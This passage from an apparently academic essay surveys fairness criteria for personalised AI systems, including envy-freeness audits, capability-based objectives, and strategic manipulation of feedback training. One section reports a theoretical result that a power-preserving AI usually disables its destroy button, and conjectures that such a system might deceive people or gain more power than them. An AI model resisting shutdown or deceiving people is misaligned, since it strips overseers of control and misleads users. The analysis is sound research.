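Envy-freeness also makes no sense for some decisions. When there are two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one, as with a loan decision, envy-freeness requires giving every applicant the same chance of approval. Balcan and colleagues agree that this would be unreasonable.

*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) applies envy-freeness to groups. Its condition, *preferred treatment*, requires that no group would benefit more from another group's classifier than from its own. Groups are easier to sample than individuals, but a group can be content on average while some of its members would much rather have another group's classifier.

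### Auditing a recommender for envy

*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) introduces an audit that looks for envy among users of a working system. The audit shows some users recommendations the system would have made to someone else and records how they respond.

They treat this as a bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. For a given user, the options are her own recommendations and those of a number of other users. The audit keeps a range of plausible values for how much she likes each option, and narrows it with every response:

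1. If another user's recommendations are almost certainly no more than a small margin $\varepsilon$ better than her own, the audit stops testing them.
2. If another user's recommendations are almost certainly better than her own, it reports envy.
3. If no options are left to test, it certifies that she has no envy greater than $\varepsilon$.

Showing people recommendations meant for others could make the service worse for them, so the audit also limits how much they can lose. Let $r_0$ be the average reward from her own recommendations, let $r_1,\dots,r_t$ be the average rewards from the options shown to her in the first $t$ steps, and let $\alpha$ be the largest loss allowed, as a fraction of $r_0$. However long the audit has run, it must satisfy

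$$r_1+r_2+\dots+r_t\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,r_0.$$

If she would like 60% of her own recommendations and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the recommendations she has been shown so far must have had at least a 57% chance of pleasing her, on average. When the audit risks breaking this limit, it goes back to showing her own recommendations. The guarantee holds with a probability that the auditor sets in advance.

Comparing every user with every other user would take too long on a large platform, so Do and colleagues also define a weaker certificate. It allows a small fraction of users to be envious, and each of the rest to envy a small fraction of other users. If both fractions are 10% and the confidence level is 95%, the audit only needs to compare 41 users with 75 others each, however many users the platform has.

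They tried it on music listening data from Last.fm, with about 1,900 users, and on film ratings from MovieLens, with 2,000. No real users took part. Since nobody has rated every film, an algorithm filled in the missing preferences, and the researchers treated the completed table as the users' true preferences. A second algorithm then learned from 70% of the table and made recommendations.

The amount of envy depended on how many differences in taste the recommender could represent. With a single factor, it recommended the same popular items to everyone, and there was no envy. With a few more factors, envy appeared, because the system served some tastes better than others. Envy fell again as the number of factors grew.

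Do and colleagues also measured the effect of penalizing a recommender for unequal satisfaction among users. When all users got their best recommendations, nobody envied anyone. Adding the penalty lowered total satisfaction from 1,726 to 1,552 on Last.fm and from 1,761 to 1,671 on MovieLens. It also left 61% of Last.fm users and 13% of MovieLens users preferring someone else's recommendations by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. These users are in the same position as A under maximin, who was as satisfied as B but had only 3 units and a reason to want B's 9.

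When the audit ran on recommenders whose users had envy, those users got better recommendations on average during the test, because the audit found some that suited them better than their usual ones. Where there was no envy, the audit made recommendations slightly worse, and more so when the limit on losses was looser. Do and colleagues leave it to the auditor to make sure that showing one user another's recommendations doesn't violate anyone's privacy, which would be harder with a language model that remembers its users' conversations.

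### Personalised language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether users of a personalised language model, or groups of them, would prefer versions made for others to their own. The closest experiments let people compare their own version with general ones, or swap users' profiles and measure something other than preference.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The personalised model was fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings and also on that person's own, which it used through ten learned vectors. The pooled model was fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together. The other two were a model given a written description of the person and the unmodified base model. After one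 response from each, people chose the personalised model in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one in 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model 1.46 points higher on a scale of 100.

Giving each participant a fifth model with another person's ten vectors would have tested for envy. The small gap suggests there would have been little, since versions that hardly differ from a common model can't differ much from each other. Simulated participants would be a poor substitute for real ones. When GPT-4o played the participants and was shown their real conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant in 40.1% of trials, while people's own ratings matched the favourite in their rankings in 68.8%.

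Other researchers have swapped profiles between users. *PRIME* (2025) replaced users' profiles and personal model weights with those of more or less similar users, and every measure of performance fell. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), using another person's learned representation lowered a score for word overlap with the target user's text from 0.42 to 0.34. But some of this loss may have little to do with personal preferences. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found that using a random user's history lowered accuracy at sorting news articles by 10.1 percentage points, and that a list of topic labels alone reproduced 86% of the gap. For people the system hadn't seen in training, their own history was only 0.65 points better than a similar user's, and the uncertainty range included zero.

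Even a large average loss from swapping profiles wouldn't rule out envy. Suppose a person's own profile gives her 80% accuracy, eight other people's give her 60%, and one gives her 85%. A random swap lowers her accuracy by about 17 points on average, but one other profile would still serve her better. A test for envy has to look for the best alternative, and among hundreds of noisy measurements one will look better than her own by luck. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with the simpler question of whether personalisation helps every group, and identifies settings in which any test of this has a high chance of being wrong.

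People may also envy someone who has no profile. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged 54.6% of personalised responses to be no better than generic ones. If some users have turned personalisation off, others might well prefer the responses those users get.

Asking a language model whether a division is fair wouldn't replace such a test either. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same divisions of imaginary treasure that 150 people had judged. The models were more likely than people to call envy-free divisions fair, and they judged divisions that met only weaker criteria more strictly than people did.

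### Rare tastes and equally bad service

Under envy-freeness, B gets nothing extra for his expensive taste. He and A get 6 units each, whether his wishes take three times or thirty times as many units to satisfy as hers. The labeller who rejects nearly everything has no claim to extra either, unless she would reject another person's version less often than her own.

This assumes that B could use A's units as well as his own. In a personalised system, people receive finished versions, and effort that went into A's version may be of little use to B. Suppose that a unit spent on her version is worth a fraction $s$ of a unit spent on his, as he sees it. If he gets $b$ of the 12 units, he doesn't envy her as long as $b\ge s(12-b)$, which means

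$$b\ \ge\ \frac{12s}{1+s}.$$

| Value to B of effort spent on A's version | Least effort for B that avoids envy |
|---|---|
| The same as effort on his own | 6 units |
| Half as much | 4 units |
| A tenth as much | 1.1 units |
| None | 0 units |

The result no longer depends on how much effort B's wishes take, but he is now at a disadvantage if they are rare. If he wants only metrical verse and A's version writes none, the developer can spend all 12 units of effort on her and he still won't envy her. The test protects people with common tastes, because somebody else's version would suit them, but does little for people with unusual ones. A blind user whose version doesn't describe images has no reason to want a sighted user's version if it doesn't either. The developer could avoid this by testing for envy over effort instead of finished versions, which again gives everyone 6 units.

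A system can also pass an envy-freeness test by serving everyone equally badly. One of the recommenders that Do and colleagues audited passed because its choices were close to random, so users got much the same recommendations. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) covers services that recommend people to each other, and notes that a policy without envy on either side always exists. Recommending everyone equally often would be such a policy, but it wouldn't be very helpful. A developer whose personalised model fails the test can pass by switching personalisation off, even if that leaves every user worse off.

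Requiring efficiency as well would prevent this, but efficiency is hard to verify for a language model because one would have to know the best policy for everyone. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) adds a condition that is easier to check, which is that each group must do at least as well with the personalised model as with a generic one. The developer could then no longer remove envy by making people's versions worse than the generic model. However, the blind user would still have no complaint if the generic model didn't describe images either.

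## Can a training objective count what people are able to do?

A blind user whose model doesn't describe images can't do as much with it as other people can, even if she gets an equal share of the developer's effort, envies nobody and says she is content. The economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1979 that equality should concern what people are able to do and be, and his proposal grew into the capability approach.

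### Sen's two arguments

Sen argues against measuring resources because people differ in what they can do with them. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with disability. A train ticket doesn't get a wheelchair user to work if the station has no ramp, and a computer doesn't get a blind person online if it can't run a screen reader. Sen thought the problem went beyond a few hard cases, because everyone's needs vary with health, climate, work and body size.

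Capability theorists use the term "conversion factor" for anything that helps or hinders people in using a resource. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) distinguishes personal factors such as reading skills, social ones such as gender norms, and environmental ones such as climate. A bicycle lets a person do much more in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert.

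Sen's argument against measuring satisfaction is that deprived people may report contentment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes his remark that someone with few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in comfort. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Suppose two people get the same use from each unit of effort, but one has learned to expect little and reports twice as much satisfaction from any given amount. Maximin applied to reported satisfaction would give that person 4 of 12 units and the other 8.

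Approval can also mislead when people are not deprived. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs, leaving them with value judgements that weren't really their own, or leading them to act against their own values. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater risk. The study measured risk rather than actual loss of ability, but it gives developers a reason not to infer ability from approval.

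Sen's alternative distinguishes functionings, what a person actually does or is, from capabilities, the functionings she could achieve if she chose to. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving are both undernourished, as Ratti and Graves note, but only the first could eat. A log of what users do with a model can't capture this difference. Few people keep asking for image descriptions from a model that can't provide them, so someone reading the log may conclude that nobody wants them.

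### Which capabilities count?

Not every capability deserves support. Ratti and Graves give the example of being able to become a hitman. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with other people and control over one's material environment. She holds that a government must secure a threshold level of each for every citizen, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Ratti and Graves add that it isn't clear where the thresholds lie.

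Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities, and Lundgard likewise leaves the choice to a democratic process among the people affected. A developer could start testing a model against Nussbaum's list now, although some users may not share her view of what matters. Under Sen's approach, the developer has no list to test against until people agree on one, and a minority may have trouble getting its needs included. Lundgard stresses that the process should not amount to majority rule.

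Lundgard outlines the process in five steps:

1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people affected.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, such as ratings or written testimony.
3. If everyone prefers numbers, convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the indicators, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, and then raise the baseline.

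The averaging step fits poorly with Nussbaum's thresholds. A user who scores 1 on four capabilities and 0 on the fifth averages 0.8, which is above a baseline of 0.7 even though she lacks one capability entirely. Setting a separate baseline for each capability would avoid this.

Lundgard also discusses a text-prediction system whose developers wanted to make it more accurate for the group it served worst, speakers of African American English. Their method resembles maximin, with accuracy in place of satisfaction. But some speakers may find a phone that predicts their dialect convenient, while others may find it insulting. The developers' test could not show how speakers would react, because they had anonymous online workers rate the system as if they were speakers of the dialect.

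Gabriel compares six things an AI system could be aligned with, from a person's literal instructions to moral values. One is the person's interests, which he suggests understanding partly through capabilities. This would avoid relying on adaptive preferences, and he thinks people disagree less about the basic elements of well-being than about most values. His main reservation is that a developer who knew everyone's interests would still need a way to weigh one person's against another's.

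London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, write the approach as a formula. A person's functionings are

$$b=f(x;\,s,\,c),$$

where $x$ is the resources she has, $s$ is the society she lives in, $c$ is her own characteristics, and $f$ is the way she uses the resources. Her freedom is the set of every $b$ that she could reach by choosing a different $x$ or $f$. For the blind user, the model is part of $x$ and her eyesight is part of $c$. London and Heidari refuse to put the members of this set on a single scale, because that would imply that any part of a life may be traded for any other. They instead give people a claim to function above a threshold in each of several areas of life. They intend the formula as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not as something to automate.

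Ratti and Graves propose auditing which conversion factors a system's designers assume its users have. Their best-known case is a health-risk algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. It used past spending on health care as a measure of need, which works only for people who can get health care. They also imagine a programme that uses AI to decide which people with diabetes should receive free meals. Its designers might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, and overlook people without secure housing.

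An audit like this could find that a model fails blind users, but it doesn't produce a number for training to increase.

### Counting attainable goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a number that measures what people are able to do. They first set it out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they chose several of the formulas for convenience. In the 2026 version, they derive most of the formulas from explicit conditions. They avoid choosing between capabilities by counting any state of affairs that a person might conceivably want.

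The AI system needs a world model, which predicts what could happen next given what everyone does. It also needs a model of how a person would act if she had a given goal. It forms no belief about which goals she actually has. A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world in which she would have what she wanted. Her capability to attain it from the present state $s$ is

$$C(g,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is one of those states,}\\ \gamma\;\mathbb{E}\left[C(g,s')\right] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

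where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If the world comes to an end state without the goal, $C$ is 0. This makes $C$ a discounted probability of success. With $\gamma=0.9$, a goal that she is certain to attain in two steps counts 0.81, and one that she has an even chance of attaining in two steps counts about 0.4. Heitzig and Potham's conditions on $C$ would also allow more complicated formulas, and they say openly that they picked the simplest.

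Her individual power, in bits, combines all the possible goals:

$$I=\log_2\sum_{g}C(g,s)^{\zeta}$$

Each part of this formula follows from conditions on how power should behave:

| Condition | What it forces |
|---|---|
| All goals count alike, greater capability for any goal means more power, goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A sum with one term per goal |
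| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Terms that grow faster than $C$ does |
| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher | Terms of the form $C^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ above 1 |
| Power over two unconnected matters adds up | The logarithm |

If a person can choose between $k$ goals and be sure of attaining whichever she chooses, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits. Two certain options give her 1 bit and four give her 2. Heitzig and Potham favour squaring each goal's probability of success ($\zeta=2$), which gives reliability a lot of weight. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is then worth $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

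### From one person to everybody

Let $N_h$ be the sum inside person $h$'s logarithm. It is her effective number of attainable goals, and her power is $\log_2 N_h$. The present power of everyone together is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h N_h^{-\xi}=\xi\,\log_2 M_{-\xi}(N_1,\dots,N_n)-\log_2 n,$$

where $\xi$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. $M_{-\xi}$ is the power mean from the first section, with exponent $-\xi$. For a fixed number of people, maximising $P$ therefore comes to the same thing as maximising a power mean of how many goals each person can attain.

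Suppose $\xi=1$, and one person can achieve 4 goals with certainty and another can achieve 2. Then $P=-\log_2(\tfrac14+\tfrac12)=0.415$. Doubling the first person's goals to 8 raises $P$ to 0.678, but doubling the second person's to 4 raises it to 1.

The exponent has to be negative because Heitzig and Potham require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, counts as an improvement. If one person has 4 bits of power and another has 2, moving one bit leaves both with 3, and their numbers of goals change from 16 and 4 to 8 and 8. The geometric mean stays 8, so an exponent of 0 treats the transfer as neutral, and positive exponents treat it as a loss. Heitzig and Potham also require that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave $P$ unchanged, which also rules out exponents of 0 and above.

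With satisfaction, only exponents below 0 gave B more than half of the effort for his expensive taste. Heitzig and Potham's conditions allow only those exponents, so any protection against expensive tastes has to come from counting goals instead of satisfaction. Counting goals also provides the common scale that most power means need, because a count has a natural zero and everyone's count uses the same unit as long as everyone has the same list of possible goals.

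Heitzig and Potham also prove that if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi}-1$, no gain in power for $k$ people who have 1 bit of choice each can make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to 0. At $\xi=1$ this protects her against one other person but not two. With two others, the sum in the formula starts at $3\times\tfrac12=1.5$. After her loss it is 1 plus their two terms, which is below 1.5 once each of them has more than 4 goals. Protecting her against a million others would take a $\xi$ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham concede that so much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The same limit applies to halving anyone's number of goals when everyone starts with the same number, so the last bit is special only in comparison with people who already have more.

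The long-term objective adds future moments and uncertainty:

$$L=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\,\right]$$

Here $P_u$ is everyone's power at time $u$, $t$ is the present, and $\gamma_r$ discounts the future. The conditions on time and on uncertainty each allow formulas that penalise variation, ignore it or reward it. Heitzig and Potham choose formulas that penalise it, with positive $\eta$ and $\rho$. If both are 1 and discounting is negligible, a population with 1 bit now and 1 bit later scores 0, while one with 0 bits now and 2 later scores −0.32. For a single moment, 1 bit for certain scores 1, while an even chance of 0 or 2 bits scores 0.68.

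The measure first combines everyone's power at each moment, then combines the moments. An appendix to the paper gives the opposite order, in which each person first gets a figure for lifetime power. The AI system takes better-scoring actions more often, but doesn't always take the one with the highest score. The paper's reason is that the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could sacrifice whatever it misses.

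### What an AI system would do under this objective

Heitzig and Potham prove four results about simple situations, including one about how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. If she is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option, the best menu at $\zeta=2$ has about 19 options. She would pick the one she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 83% on a menu of five. Heitzig and Potham present this result as a safeguard against overwhelming people, but 19 options might still overwhelm quite a few.

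Another result is that if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the system does best by asking for confirmation once. This raises her capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the delay. The paper also shows that the system gains by committing in advance to how it will respond, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

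The last result concerns a system with a pause button and a destroy button. The system usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are too likely to press it or would lose too much power while the system was off. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. A system that overestimated its own usefulness would also disable the destroy button, and people might then have good reason to want that button to work.

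Other consequences are conjectures. If everyone gains power from resources at the same rate, the system should generally divide them equally, except where power rises very steeply with resources. It should follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and tend not to give anyone the means to harm themselves or others. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when true beliefs would leave them less able to get what they want. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

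The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests and methods for large systems to a companion paper. Most published experiments use an older measure called empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens afterwards. Someone in a locked room has more empowerment if she has the key. Empowerment can be calculated without a list of goals, but Heitzig and Potham object that it doesn't account for people's mistakes or what they might want to achieve.

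*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses empowerment to train a coding assistant. The method takes code that people have written and finds the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that predictable part and leave the design decisions to the programmer, so it doesn't have to guess what she is trying to build. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well existing assistants support people's agency. In one test, a simulated student asks for guidance on a question but asks not to be told the answer. The assistant scores well if it helps without giving the answer away, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone learns from the help.

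Neither of these addresses conflicts between people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid with walls and boxes. The assistant could move the boxes and learned to maximise the user's empowerment. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with its empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of the generated environments. More capable assistants did not always harm the bystander more.

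That assistant's objective left out the bystander's loss, whereas Heitzig and Potham's $P$ includes everyone in the world model. If the user and the bystander can each achieve 4 goals and $\xi=1$, then $P$ is 1. An action that raises the user's number to 8 and reduces the bystander's to 2 lowers $P$ to 0.68, so the system would usually avoid that action.

### Expensive tastes and closed doors

B's taste for metrical verse doesn't affect this objective, because the system has no information about it. Anybody might want verse, so if the model can't write it, everyone has one fewer attainable goal.

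Suppose ten people share a model, there are 20 possible goals, and each goal is either certain or impossible for each person. The model can't yet write verse. One of the ten is blind, and nine of the other goals need image descriptions, which the model can't yet provide either. The developer can afford to add one of the two behaviours:

| Model | Goals open to each sighted person | Goals open to the blind person | $P$ at $\xi=1$ |
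|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 19 | 10 | 0.80 |
| With verse | 20 | 11 | 0.89 |
| With image descriptions | 19 | 19 | 0.93 |

Counting what people are able to do favours image descriptions over verse, although the method of equal shares treated the two behaviours alike when each had one supporter. The developer doesn't have to decide that one is a need and the other a taste, because blindness puts many goals out of reach and the lack of verse only one. Nobody's ratings enter the calculation, so it makes no difference whether the blind person is cheerful, and the labeller who rejects nearly everything gets nothing extra. People might still gain by pretending to be unable to do things. Someone who cares more about verse than about the other 19 goals together also has no way to make that count.

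The result changes in a larger population, because verse adds a goal for everyone while image descriptions help only the blind person. With one blind person, verse scores higher once the population reaches 16 at $\xi=1$, or nearly 600 at $\xi=10$. So here too, small conveniences for the majority can outweigh rare needs unless the developer chooses a very large $\xi$.

The speaker of a language the system handles less efficiently differs from the lover of verse, because everything she might ask for takes three times the effort. Suppose that in a personalised system A can attain one goal per unit of effort and this speaker can attain a third of a goal. At $\xi=1$, the objective gives A 4.4 of 12 units and her 7.6, the same split as between A and B at $p=-1$. The objective compensates for a disadvantage that affects all of a person's goals, whatever its cause.

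### Who lists the goals?

The developer in the example could get the opposite result by describing verse in more detail. If the list has ten separate goals for sonnets, limericks and other forms, verse opens ten goals for everybody. $P$ is then 1.47 with verse and still 0.93 with image descriptions. Only uneven detail distorts the result, because splitting every goal into ten would raise everyone's count tenfold and leave the ranking the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem in an appendix and note that someone could exploit it deliberately.

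Because all goals count alike, uneven detail matters more. Gabriel gives the example of a person who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in a field, a goal some philosophers consider worthless. In Heitzig and Potham's sum, being able to do this counts as much as being able to read. The sum also counts being able to become a hitman, though the people he killed would lose all their goals, which would normally lower $P$. Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities excludes both goals because she decides in advance what matters.

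The choice of goals also determines whether expensive tastes give people a claim to more. Cohen's man with the painful muscles lacks nothing if the list contains only "move one's arms", but he has a claim to his medicine if it also contains "move one's arms without pain". Louis could gain a claim to claret in the same way, because a goal can be any set of states, including those in which he is enjoying himself, and he needs claret to enjoy himself. One such goal would make little difference, but a list that described his enjoyment in great detail would give him much of what equal welfare gave him.

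Heitzig and Potham suggest two ways to list possible goals without having the developer choose them. One is to derive typical human goals from what large language models have learned, which would favour goals that people often write about. The other is to treat every possible state of the world model as a goal. The list's detail would then depend on the world model's, and a model that recorded every difference between two poems but few between two images would again favour verse. They include the choice of possible goals and of this level of detail among the things that could go wrong in building such a system.

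They also consider weighting each goal by how likely the system thinks a person is to have it. A system that started with no beliefs about people's goals and learned quickly would become an ordinary assistant that serves their actual wishes. Weighting would reduce the influence of goals involving blades of grass, but if the system learned that Louis wanted claret and little else, it would give claret most of the weight.

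## Which criteria can stakeholders still manipulate?

A developer who stops asking people how satisfied they are still has to rely on them for other information. Equal shares depend on ballots; markets and resource equivalents depend on how people trade one thing against another; and a capability measure depends on what people appear able to do. People can misrepresent all of these. Whether that makes these criteria better or worse than reported satisfaction depends on how easily people can manipulate ordinary training from feedback.

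### What honesty costs in training from feedback

Understating one's satisfaction isn't the only lie that works under maximin. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who adopt a false set of preferences and answer every comparison accordingly. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group, is not strategyproof. Their example has two labellers and two responses, each with two features that one could call accuracy and warmth:

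| | Accuracy | Warmth | Value to labeller 1 | Value to labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Response *b* | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Labeller 1 cares only about accuracy, and labeller 2 cares about both features equally. Maximin picks *a*, because its lowest value is 1/2 and the lowest value of *b* is 3/8. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, *a* appears to be worth nothing to her. Maximin then switches to *b*, and her satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4. (If the model may mix the two responses, it gives *b* four times out of seven, and she still gains.)

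A single liar can do far more damage when the objective is the ordinary mean. Suppose one labeller gets a tiny benefit from response *b* and nothing from response *a*, while everyone else values *a* highly and gets nothing from *b*. If *b* also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, she can claim to care intensely about that feature. The developer then trains the model to give *b*, and total satisfaction falls from nearly the highest possible to almost zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for the method that Zhong and colleagues designed for the utilitarian objective.

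Making the method strategyproof can do just as much harm. With $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method will in some cases lose at least $(k-1)/k$ of the average satisfaction that the best policy would give. For ten labellers that is 90%, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that loss.

The proof turns elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes a response, and each voter becomes a labeller who values her first choice at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof way to run elections. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three candidates can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

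Suppose the dictator's favourite is the response that the other nine labellers like least, and her second choice is the one they like most. Her favourite then gives a total satisfaction of about 1, while her second choice would have given almost 10. A method that only chooses between two fixed responses avoids dictatorship, but everyone may value both at almost 0. Lotteries don't solve the problem, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with choices between fixed pairs. If there are many responses, and all ten labellers have different favourites but the same second choice, such a lottery will rarely pick that second choice.

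The figure of $(k-1)/k$ measures success by average satisfaction, so it doesn't apply to a developer who wants equal shares or equal capabilities. But whatever the developer wants, a strategyproof rule that uses people's rankings to choose one shared model must be a dictatorship if it uses no lotteries, at least three models could win, and people may rank them in any order. Any other rule under these conditions can be manipulated, including maximin over equivalent chances, which C manipulated by overstating the value of her own best policy.

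The developer can avoid this either by restricting what people may want or report, or by giving people separate outcomes. In a personalised system, a person who cares only about her own version is indifferent to what everybody else gets, so the theorem's assumption that people may rank outcomes in any order no longer holds.

### A median instead of a mean

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that everyone's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can set each feature independently. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model on the medians.

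Suppose three labellers give formality weights of 2, −1 and −2. The mean is −1/3, so a model trained on it would be informal. If the first labeller reports 4, the mean becomes +1/3 and the model becomes formal. The median is −1 in both cases. She could move it only by reporting a weight below −1, which would take it further from what she wants. Because the developer can set each feature separately, a model trained on the medians pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction of its median's sign. Using the median therefore amounts to a majority vote on every feature, and if the developer knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying.

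But the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons, and an error can change the sign of a median that is close to zero. The method handles this uncertainty by assuming the worst case among all plausible weights, which leaves a small incentive to lie. The most anyone can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This maximum also depends on how well each labeller's comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a lie could push the model in any direction.

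If people report honestly, the model approaches the best average satisfaction as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. But doubling the number of labellers means each must answer about four times as many comparisons to keep the estimation error within the same bound.

Both the assumptions and the convergence are open to doubt. A developer often can't set features independently, since a shorter answer is usually less complete. The convergence also requires the median weight to be close to the mean, which it isn't when a few people care far more than the rest. Suppose one labeller in ten is blind and gives image descriptions a weight of 10, while the others find them a slight nuisance and give them −0.1. The mean is 0.91 and the median is −0.1, so the model won't describe images however many people take part. Other researchers have proposed paying labellers in a way that rewards honesty,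 but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Hiding support for what will win anyway

Voters who can only approve or reject options can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer one. In *Temporal Elections*, Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) study groups that make a series of decisions, such as friends choosing a restaurant for every meal of a trip, and measure each person's satisfaction by the number of decisions that go her way. Picking the most popular option each time maximises total satisfaction, and no one can gain by lying about what they approve.

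Maximin remains easy to manipulate even with these ballots. Elkind and colleagues prove that, in general, no version without lotteries meets even non-obvious manipulability, a very weak condition that only requires that no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than honesty. Maximin can meet this condition if everyone approves at least one option in every decision and ties go to the outcome that leximin prefers, but even then it isn't strategyproof in general.

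A rule that balances decisions against each other by giving more say to people who lost earlier ones also gives stakeholders a reason to pretend they lost. The simplest way to do this is to oppose an option they like that will win anyway, a tactic Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) analyse in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*.

In one example, three people decide two issues by maximin. They all want the same option on the first issue, but each wants a different option on the second. If everyone is honest, the second issue may go to the first person on a tie-break. The second person can change this by pretending to oppose the unanimous option. That option still wins, but she now appears to have got nothing, so maximin requires giving her the second issue. Everyone is equally satisfied according to the reported preferences, but she actually gets what she wants on both issues.

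Lackner and colleagues prove that people can gain by free-riding under every rule in two large families except the utilitarian rule, which treats every issue separately. The first family, which includes maximin, weights people by how satisfied they are compared with others. In the second, each further decision in a person's favour counts for less.

Free-riding can also backfire if the group decides one issue at a time. Suppose a person who has won $s$ decisions has a weight of $1/(s+1)$ in the next one, and a voter has three allies and four opponents. All eight want the same option on the first issue. On the second, she and all her allies want one option and her opponents want another. On the third, she and her first ally face two of the opponents. On the fourth, she and her second ally face the other two. People who aren't involved in an issue don't vote on it. The table shows the total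 weight on each side:

| Issue | If she is honest | If she opposes the first option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She gets what she wants | She gets what she wants, but it doesn't count for her |
| 2 | 2.00 against 2.00, and she loses the tie-break | 2.50 against 2.00, and she wins |
| 3 | 1.00 against 0.67, and she wins | 0.83 against 1.00, and she loses |
| 4 | 0.83 against 0.67, and she wins | 0.83 against 1.00, and she loses |

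Her lie also wins the second issue for her allies, which lowers their weight and leaves her opponents with more weight than if she had told the truth. As a result, she gets what she wants on two issues instead of three.

Predicting whether free-riding will benefit the free-rider is computationally hard under these step-by-step rules, and requires knowing everyone's preferences on every issue. Under rules that settle all the issues together, even finding out whether someone can free-ride on a given issue is hard. In simulations of step-by-step decisions, Lackner and colleagues found that free-riders gained more often than they lost, but that the risk of losing was significant. An organised group that free-rides repeatedly might well accept that risk.

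### Free-riding on equal shares

The method of equal shares, in which supporters pay for behaviours out of equal portions of the budget, is open to the same lie. Suppose three stakeholders have a budget of 6, or 2 each:

| Behaviour | Cost | Wanted by |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | Stakeholder 1 |
| *b* | 4 | Stakeholders 2 and 3 |
| *c* | 3 | All three |

In the version that counts each approved behaviour as one unit of satisfaction, supporters split the cost equally, and the rule starts with the behaviour that costs each supporter least. If everyone is honest, the rule funds *c* first, and each supporter pays 1. Stakeholder 1 then has 1 left, too little for *a*, and the other two have 2 between them, too little for *b*, so the rule funds only *c*.

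If stakeholder 1 leaves *c* off her ballot, the other two pay 1.5 each for it instead of 1. She still has her 2 to spend on *a*, so she gets both behaviours she wants.

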